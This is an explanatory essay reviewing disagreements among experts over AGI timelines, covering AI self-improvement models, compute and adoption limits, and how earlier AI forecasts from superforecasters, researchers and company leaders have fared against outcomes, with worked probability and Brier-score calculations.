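Experts who expected rapid progress by 2030 mostly assumed that past trends would continue. Models had kept improving as they grew larger and were trained on more data, and many experts expected AI to start improving itself. Those who expected slow progress pointed to a shortage of good training data and to the cost of computing power, especially the energy it needs. Many also thought that faster progress would require a new kind of AI, which they didn't expect soon.

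Experts often drew opposite conclusions about future progress from the same events. One wrote that nothing since the release of ChatGPT justified expecting rapid progress over the next five years. Another called the progress over the same period "qualitatively immense" and thought the next five years could bring highly autonomous systems.

Some forecasters disagreed because they interpreted the question differently. LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, only one of which has been solved since the prize began in 2000. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. They disagreed about whether AI's gold medals in a competition for school pupils meant much for problems that can take up a whole career. Those with high forecasts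 also tended to count any meaningful help from AI, while those with low forecasts required more. Many of those with low forecasts added that the prize rules require at least two years of checking after publication, which made the question's earlier deadlines of 2027 and 2030 almost impossible to meet. A forecaster could therefore give a low probability for those years and still think highly of AI's abilities.

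Murphy and colleagues mostly report that "many" or "a few" experts gave a reason, so readers can't rank the reasons by how common they were. People may also pick a number first and find reasons for it afterwards. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary of that wave gives only the dates. The arguments from 2025 recur in what prominent forecasters wrote in 2026. Most of these arguments concern AI research done by AI, the limits of language models, the supply of computing power, and whether AI must already be at work in the economy to count as AGI.

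### Will AI research done by AI speed itself up?

If AI can do AI research, it can help build a better successor, which can then do the research faster still. Dario Amodei thinks this has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He had been less definite in January, when he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "powerful AI" could be as little as one or two years away or considerably further off. He compares powerful AI to a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, which is a much higher standard than most definitions of AGI.

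*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains how automating AI research could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which years of AI progress take months or less. It is not about the date of AGI. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Only a few thousand people now do research on the most advanced models. Because developers can copy an AI and run the copies side by side, automating this work could add the equivalent of millions more researchers.

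More researchers won't keep speeding things up if new ideas become harder to find quickly enough. Chan and colleagues measure this with a number, r, for the returns to research effort, according to 董, in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* ("'AI godfather' Hinton's first paper on recursive self-improvement"). In a simple version of such a model, r is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of the total takes twice as much work as the one before. But more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so the workforce has meanwhile grown by a factor of 2ʳ. Each doubling therefore takes

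2 ÷ 2ʳ = 2¹⁻ʳ

times as long as the previous one. If r is 0.8, each takes about 15% longer and progress slows down. If r is exactly 1, the pace of the doublings is steady. Historical data from three areas of AI research gave central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9, at which each doubling takes 13% to 46% less time than the last. On that basis, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. A year of progress at today's speed would then take about five weeks.

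This result depends on AI taking over all of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. More efficient software supplies more AI researchers, but extra copies don't help with a task that none of them can do. The standard model leaves out this distinction, so it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper describes this implication as implausible.

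The tasks that people still have to do can limit the speed of everything else. Suppose AI instantly completed 26% of the work on a new model, while people did the rest at their old speed, one step after another. The project would be

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. Even if AI did 90% of the work, it would be only ten times as fast. Anthropic reported that its systems completed 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The true speed-up could be higher than 1.35, since AI also helps people with the other 74%, or lower if some of the AI's work needs redoing.

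Anthropic's figures are the most direct evidence that AI has begun to automate AI research, but the company produced them itself and they measure activity better than results. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's staff now ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, which probably hasn't led to eight times as many discoveries. Researchers have no agreed measure of how far AI has automated AI research, so outsiders can't tell whether the rise from 1% to 26% made Anthropic's progress slightly faster or several times faster. Anthropic also calls full self-improvement "not inevitable".

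Chan and colleagues acknowledge that hardware shortages, tasks that resist automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent the explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) ("Researchers call for state control before a possible 'intelligence explosion'"). AI Impacts' respondents were far more doubtful about the first step in 2023, when their median answer gave only a 10% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043, according to 80,000 Hours. They also thought there was about an even chance of an intelligence explosion once machines could do every task. They answered long before Anthropic reported its figures, so they may have changed their minds since.

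The dispute over self-improvement is about facts, and how much it changes the date depends on how much research remains. A tenfold speed-up would cut five years of work to six months, and fifty years of work to five, so self-improvement changes the forecast most for people who think AGI is far away at today's pace. Self-improvement could also be possible but not happen. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legal limits on the speed of AI development to prevent full self-improvement. If governments adopted these limits, AGI could arrive later than he expects even if he is right about the technology.

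### Can language-model methods reach general ability?

Like Yann LeCun and most respondents to the AAAI survey, some LEAP members doubted that current methods would be enough. One expert wrote that the Millennium Prize Problems may need insights missing from models' training text, and that today's models mostly recombine patterns they have already seen. The expert expected that the hardest part of finding a better method would be persuading researchers who had built careers on language models to try something else.

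Another LEAP member argued that rewarding reasoning models for correct answers requires problems whose answers a computer can score, and that it is much less clear how to write such problems for work no human expert can do. This objection applies more to AI that surpasses the best experts than to AI that matches ordinary professionals, and definitions of AGI differ on which they require.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2034, defining it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. But he takes several of these objections seriously. He thinks progress could slow near the top of the human range, where models have less material to learn from. He also thinks models might need to keep learning on the job, as people do, and that writing notes to themselves might not be an adequate substitute.

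His main argument for an early date is that AI is already clever enough in one sense, since it can answer quantum physics questions that are harder than most office work. It still gets confused, makes things up and fails to act on its own initiative, but he thinks these weaknesses are shrinking about as fast as METR's time horizons are growing. LEAP members with high forecasts on the Millennium problems likewise thought gradual improvements would be enough, especially if models could use tools such as Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

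One LEAP expert interpreted METR's results as implying that AI time horizons grow four- to tenfold a year. In May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a time horizon of about 3.1 hours at an 80% success rate. At the expert's growth rates, that horizon would reach 170 hours, or one working month, between early 2028 and spring 2029.

These dates are much better evidence about software than about other work. METR's tasks have a clear test of success, which makes them easier to train for than managing a team or choosing a research problem whose value may not be known for years. So a model could do a month of programming on its own and still have the weakness that worries LeCun. A better test would be whether AI can take an unfamiliar job and improve at it over several months, as a new employee does.

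If language models can't reach AGI, finding a method that can might take decades longer, though even Andrej Karpathy, who is sceptical of the industry's dates, put AGI only about ten years away. Whether current methods are enough is mostly a factual question, but people also disagree about what counts as a current method. The question overlaps with the dispute about self-improvement, because language models that can't become AGI might still help researchers find a method that can.

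### Will computing power, electricity or money run out?

One LEAP member who expected slow progress thought energy would be the main limit on AI. But the panel's median forecast was that AI's share of US electricity use would rise from about 1% to 7% by 2030 and 12% by 2040. About three-quarters of the experts forecast at least 5% for 2030. Experts with high forecasts cited competition with China and the data centres that companies had already announced. Those with low forecasts cited obstacles such as permits, transmission lines and water for cooling. Some thought these obstacles would send data centres abroad, which would lower the US figure without necessarily slowing AI.

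Funding could run short before AGI is developed. The median expert expected yearly private investment in AI to double from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion in 2030, with a 25% chance that it would reach no more than $175 billion. Some experts doubted that AI would raise productivity soon enough to justify the spending, and one compared the boom to the dot-com bubble of 2000.

Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power in about 2028. He is unsure how much it would matter, because AI also improves through better algorithms, and nobody knows how far those depend on having enough chips to test new ideas. An invented example shows why this is important. Suppose that computing power has been growing fourfold a year and better algorithms have been making it three times as effective, for a combined growth of twelvefold. The table gives the number of years until the combined total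 has grown enough for AGI, if that takes a thousandfold or a millionfold increase:

| Yearly growth | Thousandfold increase | Millionfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power 4×, algorithms 3× | 2.8 years | 5.6 years |
| Computing power 1.5×, algorithms 3× | 4.6 years | 9.2 years |
| Computing power 1.5×, algorithms 1.5× | 8.5 years | 17.0 years |

The shortage delays AGI by less than two years if AGI is close and algorithms keep improving, and by more than eleven if AGI is further away and algorithms slow down. Doubts about resources therefore usually push the forecast date back by years, and by decades only for forecasters who also think AGI needs vastly more computing power than today's models.

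This disagreement is also about facts, and it helps explain why forecasters who share much of their evidence give different dates. Alexander mostly follows the AI Futures Project but prefers Eli Lifland's later dates to Daniel Kokotajlo's, partly because he doesn't fully understand Kokotajlo's argument that a shortage of computing power won't slow the improvement of algorithms. He also describes Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, as the smartest people he knows of who expect late dates.

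The same uncertainty affects self-improvement. Millions of AIs doing research would have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments, and nobody has seen what happens with so many researchers and so little computing power for each. Alexander thinks progress could die out completely or become extremely fast.

### Being able to do the work and actually doing it

Some forecasts are about what AI can do, and others are about how much work it does in practice. Alexander estimates the two separately and calls the time between them the "diffusion gap". It runs from when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it actually does half of them. He also estimates how long AI will take to get from the first of these points to being smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields.

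| Alexander's estimate | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | By 2027 | By 2034 | By 2045 |
| Further time until AI does half of these jobs | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | – |
| Further time until AI surpasses the top geniuses | Under 1 year | Under 4 years | Under 10 years |

Adding the medians gives rough dates of 2038 for AI smarter than the top geniuses and 2044 for AI doing half of all knowledge work. Alexander therefore thinks AI will probably surpass the best human minds before ordinary offices have finished adopting weaker AI. He expects AI to transform office work about ten years after it becomes able to.

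He bases the ten years partly on personal computers, which took about twenty years to spread to most jobs after becoming invaluable for those jobs. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer companies' revenue did at the same stage. He thinks the gap could be long mainly because of regulation, though he notes that it has delayed even Waymo's driverless taxis by only about five years. The gap could be short because AI capable of office work could also handle its own adoption. A company that bought computers had to hire technical staff, whereas AGI could connect itself to the company's systems and train the employees.

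A LEAP expert argued that we should expect delay even without regulation, because parts of the economy that stay slow become more serious obstacles when another part speeds up. A blockage in the Suez Canal would likewise do more damage if world shipping increased. There may be thousands of these obstacles, and many will become visible only after AI has sped up the work around them.

The dispute over whether AI must already be in use to count as AGI is mainly about definition. Two people who expect the same products and the same hiring could still give dates a decade apart if one defines AGI by its ability and the other by its effect on the economy. 80,000 Hours suggests that this difference may partly explain why AI Impacts' respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks, since they might imagine people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, that AI could do better. How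 fast companies will adopt AI is a factual question, but it affects the date only for people who include adoption in their definition.

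## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI by 2030 until people agree that AI has met the forecast's definition or 2030 ends without it. Only a few forecasts of human-level AI can be scored yet. In Donald Michie's 1972 poll, about two-thirds of the computer scientists chose 20 or 50 years, and both dates (1992 and 2022) passed without a computer showing intelligence at an adult human level. The aggregate forecast from AI Impacts' 2016 survey was more cautious, giving high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. HLMI didn't arrive, but the forecast had implied a 90% chance of that, so this one result can't show whether 10% was the right figure.

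The same kinds of forecasters have also predicted smaller things, such as test scores, prizes and sales. The dates for many of these forecasts have passed, and the results give some idea of who expected AI to advance too slowly or too quickly.

### A maths problem expected in 2054

In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open maths problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054, according to Todd. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that the answer in the previous round was 27 years, or about 2050. This forecast apparently moved later, while researchers' forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved earlier by five years.

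On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal AI system had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down, and OpenAI says it can. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours. OpenAI started the work after hearing rumours that two mathematicians had solved a related problem, which led to a dispute about credit.

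The proof is not yet fully verified. OpenAI released it with a version in Lean, a proof-checking program that rejects any step that doesn't follow from the ones before. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that Lean can't check whether the statement being proved matches the real problem, so people still have to confirm that. International Business Times reported two days after the announcement that nobody had independently verified the proof, and Todd wrote in late October that it still lacked formal validation. In late November, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counted the problem as solved, while Hindustan Times counted the Poincaré conjecture as the only Millennium problem solved so far.

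The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the $1 million prizes, can't recognise OpenAI's proof before autumn 2028 because it requires a two-year wait after publication. Mathematicians must also generally accept the proof.

The researchers' date now looks much too late even if OpenAI's proof turns out to be flawed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the next day that the proof is valid and proves the original hypothesis. But Hindustan Times reported four days later that no outsider had yet confirmed that it proves the original hypothesis. Alpöge chose the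 approach and steered the work, so a strict reader could say that AI only helped to solve the problem.

A 50% date of 2054 doesn't rule out success in 2026, so the fair question is how likely the researchers thought it was. Todd doesn't give that figure, but a rough one follows from assuming the same chance every year. If the chance reaches 50% after 30 years, the chance of success within the first two is

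1 − 0.5^(2/30) ≈ 4.5%.

Events given a 4.5% chance do sometimes happen, but when one does, the forecasters should consider whether they misjudged the subject.

Most other forecasters were surprised too. Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. According to Understanding AI, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the problems by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who expected a result like this. Todd recalls that Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy" in 2025.

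Some of these forecasts will stay unresolved for years because of how the questions are worded. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. The question requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, and Alpöge's proof so far meets neither condition.

### The olympiad gold medal

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. In 2022, superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by July 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

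The Brier score, the squared error that LEAP-style prizes can be based on, turns such a forecast into a number. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. For the olympiad the scores are:

| Forecaster | Probability | Score, since AI won gold | Score if AI had failed |
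|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.0005 |
| Specialists | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.007 |
| Someone who says 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Someone who knew nothing about AI and gave the event a 50% chance would have easily beaten both groups. The last column shows why always answering 50% is still a bad policy. If events that superforecasters rate at 2.3% happen 2.3% of the time, their average score on such questions is about 0.02, far better than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast always gets. One terrible score could therefore be bad luck, and only more questions can show whether it was.

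The tournament had three others about AI, on scores in tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading long texts (QuALITY). Superforecasters had given the results that occurred probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. If all four questions were independent, the chance of all four results would have been

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003,

or about one in 32,000. That would rule out bad luck, but the questions weren't independent. The same advances in language models raised all four results, so anyone who failed to foresee those advances would have missed every time. The four misses are closer to one large error about the speed of AI than to four separate ones. The specialists made a smaller version of the same error, giving the four results an average probability of 24.6% against the superforecasters' 9.7%.

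The participants overestimated progress in some climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much as they did. Across all 38 settled questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that continued the current trend.

### Coding tests, time horizons and revenue

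LEAP's members, who started forecasting in 2025, had seen three more years of progress, but many of their forecasts were also too low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model's score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published these figures in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%.

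This miss was less dramatic than it looks. According to a note under the institute's post, the set contained only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. Before GPT-5.2, the top four models had solved one problem each, and three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which had not been solved before. Todd gives an even higher score of 53% by the end of 2025, perhaps from a different set, since the problems change over time.

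FrontierMath, a collection of very hard maths problems with known answers, gives clearer evidence. In August 2025, Todd, a LEAP panellist, forecast a best score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026.

The forecasts of METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate have done better so far. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted a horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, during the survey, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, which was above the public's forecast but below the other two.

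The experts' forecast implied a slowdown, however. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Reaching 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, and spreading these over the 8.4 months left in the year allows seven months for each. Daniel Kokotajlo was then assuming a doubling time of four months, which would give

1.5 × 2^(8.4/4) ≈ 6.4 hours

by the end of December. Todd's own forecast was 6 hours.

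He attributes his low forecasts to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also judged gains in test scores by the number of percentage points. If a score grows by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% suggests that 10% will become 20%, not 12%. The first mistake is easier to see in hindsight, because extending a trend requires picking the right one.

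Forecasters also underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July, according to Todd. He thinks his own forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high.

### Deadlines that company leaders missed

Company leaders have mostly made the opposite error. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that grades prominent predictions, and by September 2026 it had settled five. It marked three predictions by company leaders as missed:

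| Speaker | Prediction | Deadline used |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 |
| Dario Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | 2025 |
| Sam Altman | AI agents join the workforce | 2025 |

The fourth incorrect forecast was Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim about radiologists. The only correct one was the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win an olympiad gold medal by 2025, an outcome superforecasters had thought very unlikely.

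One success in five is less damning than it sounds, because the site chooses "the loudest public predictions", and people who want attention make bolder claims than people who want to be right. Each of the three leaders' predictions is also hard to grade for a different reason.

Musk's forecast is the simplest to assess. Both dates he gave have passed, the earlier being the end of 2025. Few people would say that AI was smarter than the smartest human by the later date, even if it could outperform that person at many things.

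Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) found that this hadn't happened by September 2025. But the prediction, as the site reports it, didn't specify whose code he meant. A company that builds coding models will reach 90% long before banks do, so people could disagree by years about when the prediction came true, depending on whose code they count.

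Altman wrote only that "we may see" agents join the workforce in 2025. If "may" meant a 30% chance, he should expect such predictions to fail seven times out of ten, and we can learn almost nothing about his judgement from one failure. If he had given a number, we could compare his Brier score for this prediction with the superforecasters' score for the olympiad. Because he didn't, he would have got the credit if agents had joined the workforce, and he can point to the "may" now that a grader thinks they didn't.

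### How close AI 2027 came

The *AI 2027* scenario describes events month by month, which makes it unusually easy to check. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues compared it with what had happened and estimated that reality was moving about 70–90% as fast. At that pace, something that the scenario places two years after its publication would take between

24 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 27 months and 24 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 34 months.

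That is a delay of three to ten months, which is small for a scenario that many readers considered extreme. The grading was a self-assessment, and it required a judgment about how to combine very different predictions into one speed. On revenue, at least, the scenario was too cautious. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

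Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. He also points out that it described the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. Events have run somewhat behind the scenario, which is roughly what they expected. The comparison covers only the early part of the scenario, in which companies build better coding agents and sell more of them. Accuracy on that part is limited evidence for the scenario's most disputed claim, that progress then speeds up enormously as AI takes over AI research.

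### Who was too slow

Todd's comparison, published in October 2026, is the broadest attempt to rank these groups over the same 18 months. He finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. He suggests that a reader would have done "pretty well" by expecting whatever leaders said would happen in six months to happen in six to 18 months instead.

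This is consistent with the record of missed deadlines. Someone whose predictions all come true four months late has missed every deadline, but was still more accurate than someone who expected the same events in 2040. Todd's rule would also make AGI forecasts much less precise. If the true figure can be anything from the stated time to three times as long, Demis Hassabis's estimate of two to three years becomes two to nine years, or 2028 to 2035. Todd derived his rule from short-term predictions, so it may not apply to longer ones.

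Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he is scoring his own forecasts alongside everyone else's. He argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and that argument looks better if most people underestimated the speed of AI progress. But he reports his failures plainly. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, which he calls "woefully off". He counts about three of the numbers in his March 2025 article as on track and three or four as too slow. Three of his LEAP forecasts fell within the range he had given, and two were much too slow.

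His comparison also mixes different kinds of evidence. The panels gave numbers for named tests, so he can measure how far off they were. The leaders mostly made predictions in words rather than numbers, and someone has to judge when those have come true. So the finding that the panels were too slow is more reliable than the finding that the leaders were only slightly too fast.

### Questions that settle early

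Looking only at milestones that AI has already reached exaggerates how much forecasters have underestimated its progress. Suppose Nadia gives each of ten milestones a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and she is right on average, so five arrive by then and five arrive later. By 2026, two have arrived. Someone who reviews only those two finds that both came at least 14 years before 2040 and concludes that she badly underestimates AI. The five that will arrive after 2040 can't yet count in her favour, because nobody knows which ones they are.

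The maths forecast in AI Impacts' survey is open to this objection, because Todd and others noticed it when AI solved such problems early. The same researchers forecast many other tasks, and some of those will probably take longer than they expected. In the 2023 round, for instance, Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave AI at least an even chance of building a payment processing site from scratch by 2028, and at least an even chance of writing a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new one by then. AI could do either task before 2028, but a failure to meet that date can't be confirmed until it arrives.

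A fairer test counts the milestones AI hasn't reached as well as those it has. About six years after AI Impacts' 2016 survey, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at the survey's 32 milestones. By then AI was writing school essays but still couldn't fold laundry or beat the best players of the video game *Angry Birds*. The article concluded that the researchers had, overall, got the speed of progress "just right". It predates the advances of 2025 and 2026, but it shows that researchers haven't always underestimated how fast AI would progress.

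Questions with a fixed date avoid the problem, because they settle on that date whatever happens. The best recent set comes from a survey by the AI Digest, a newsletter, in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Here are the main results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*:

| Measure | Value when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
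| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

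(OpenAI's o3 model raised some of the starting values while the survey was open.)

These forecasters were close on two of the five tests, too low on two and too high on one. They were an unusual group, since the AI Digest recruited them mostly through social media and its own readers, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. But their forecasts show that a group that expected fast progress to continue could foresee the progress of 2025.

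Epoch AI was most struck by the revenue error and checked whether the question had misled forecasters. The question's starting figure of $4.7 billion was several months old, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion, so the outdated figure explains only part of the error.

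The LEAP forecasts for the end of 2026 fall somewhere between the two kinds of question. They have a fixed date, but the best score on a test can only go up, so a forecast can prove too low before the year ends but can't prove too high until it is over. Todd published his comparison in October, when he could count only the forecasts that were already too low. The remaining forecasts settle in January 2027 and could weaken his conclusion a little, but a forecast of 32% will still be too low on a test where models have already scored 94%.

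### From test scores to AGI dates

Even if experts' forecasts for mathematics were years too late, their AGI forecasts aren't necessarily too late by the same amount. In December 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 there would be HLMI, meaning AI that can do every task better than human workers. That was about twelve years before they expected AI to solve a major open maths problem, so they evidently thought solving one was harder. AI has now apparently solved such a problem, but models still can't do every job. Either HLMI is much closer than the researchers thought, or solving famous problems is a weaker sign of general ability than they assumed.

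Mathematics suits AI unusually well because programs such as Lean can check an answer no matter how it was reached. *Understanding AI* suggests that models might solve the hardest maths problems and still struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding. Epoch AI similarly says that RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real AI research, which involves millions of lines of code.

Hinton's forecast about radiologists illustrates the difference between doing well on a test and doing a job. He said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training for the profession. AI Forecast Ledger marked this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17%, from 30,723 to 36,024. But a rise in employment doesn't show that AI reads scans worse than people do. Hinton could have been partly right about the software's abilities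 even if his career advice was bad.

An older analysis, published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, found the same pattern across many AI forecasts from a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. The analysis came with a caution that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results. Revenue has since grown faster than almost anyone predicted, which breaks the pattern and suggests that customers find the systems useful and aren't only impressed by their benchmark scores.

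The wider economy has changed much less. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and they were right. Their success doesn't favour late dates for AGI over early ones, because people who disagreed about AGI made the same forecast. Todd argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and in the same article wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". Given Scott Alexander's "diffusion gap", one would also expect a slow start.

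Two studies have tested whether accuracy on short-term questions is related to people's views of the long term. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it by then, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Those who expected it earlier tended to forecast higher test scores, though some people with later dates also expect scores to rise quickly but don't think the tests measure much. In the 2022 tournament, the institute also found no significant correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks, including the risk from AI.

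The record is therefore more useful for correcting a group's general expectations than for deciding whose AGI date to trust. Superforecasters were furthest off on the olympiad and the other AI tests, so they have good reason to expect faster progress than they used to, and their LEAP forecasts had already moved that way by spring 2026. How much earlier they should expect AGI depends on how much of the remaining work resembles mathematics and programming, which no forecasting question resolved so far has measured.

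The institute will resolve the tournament's AGI question in 2030 by checking whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%. If he has, the groups' Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83. If he hasn't, the scores will barely differ, at 0.0001 and 0.008.
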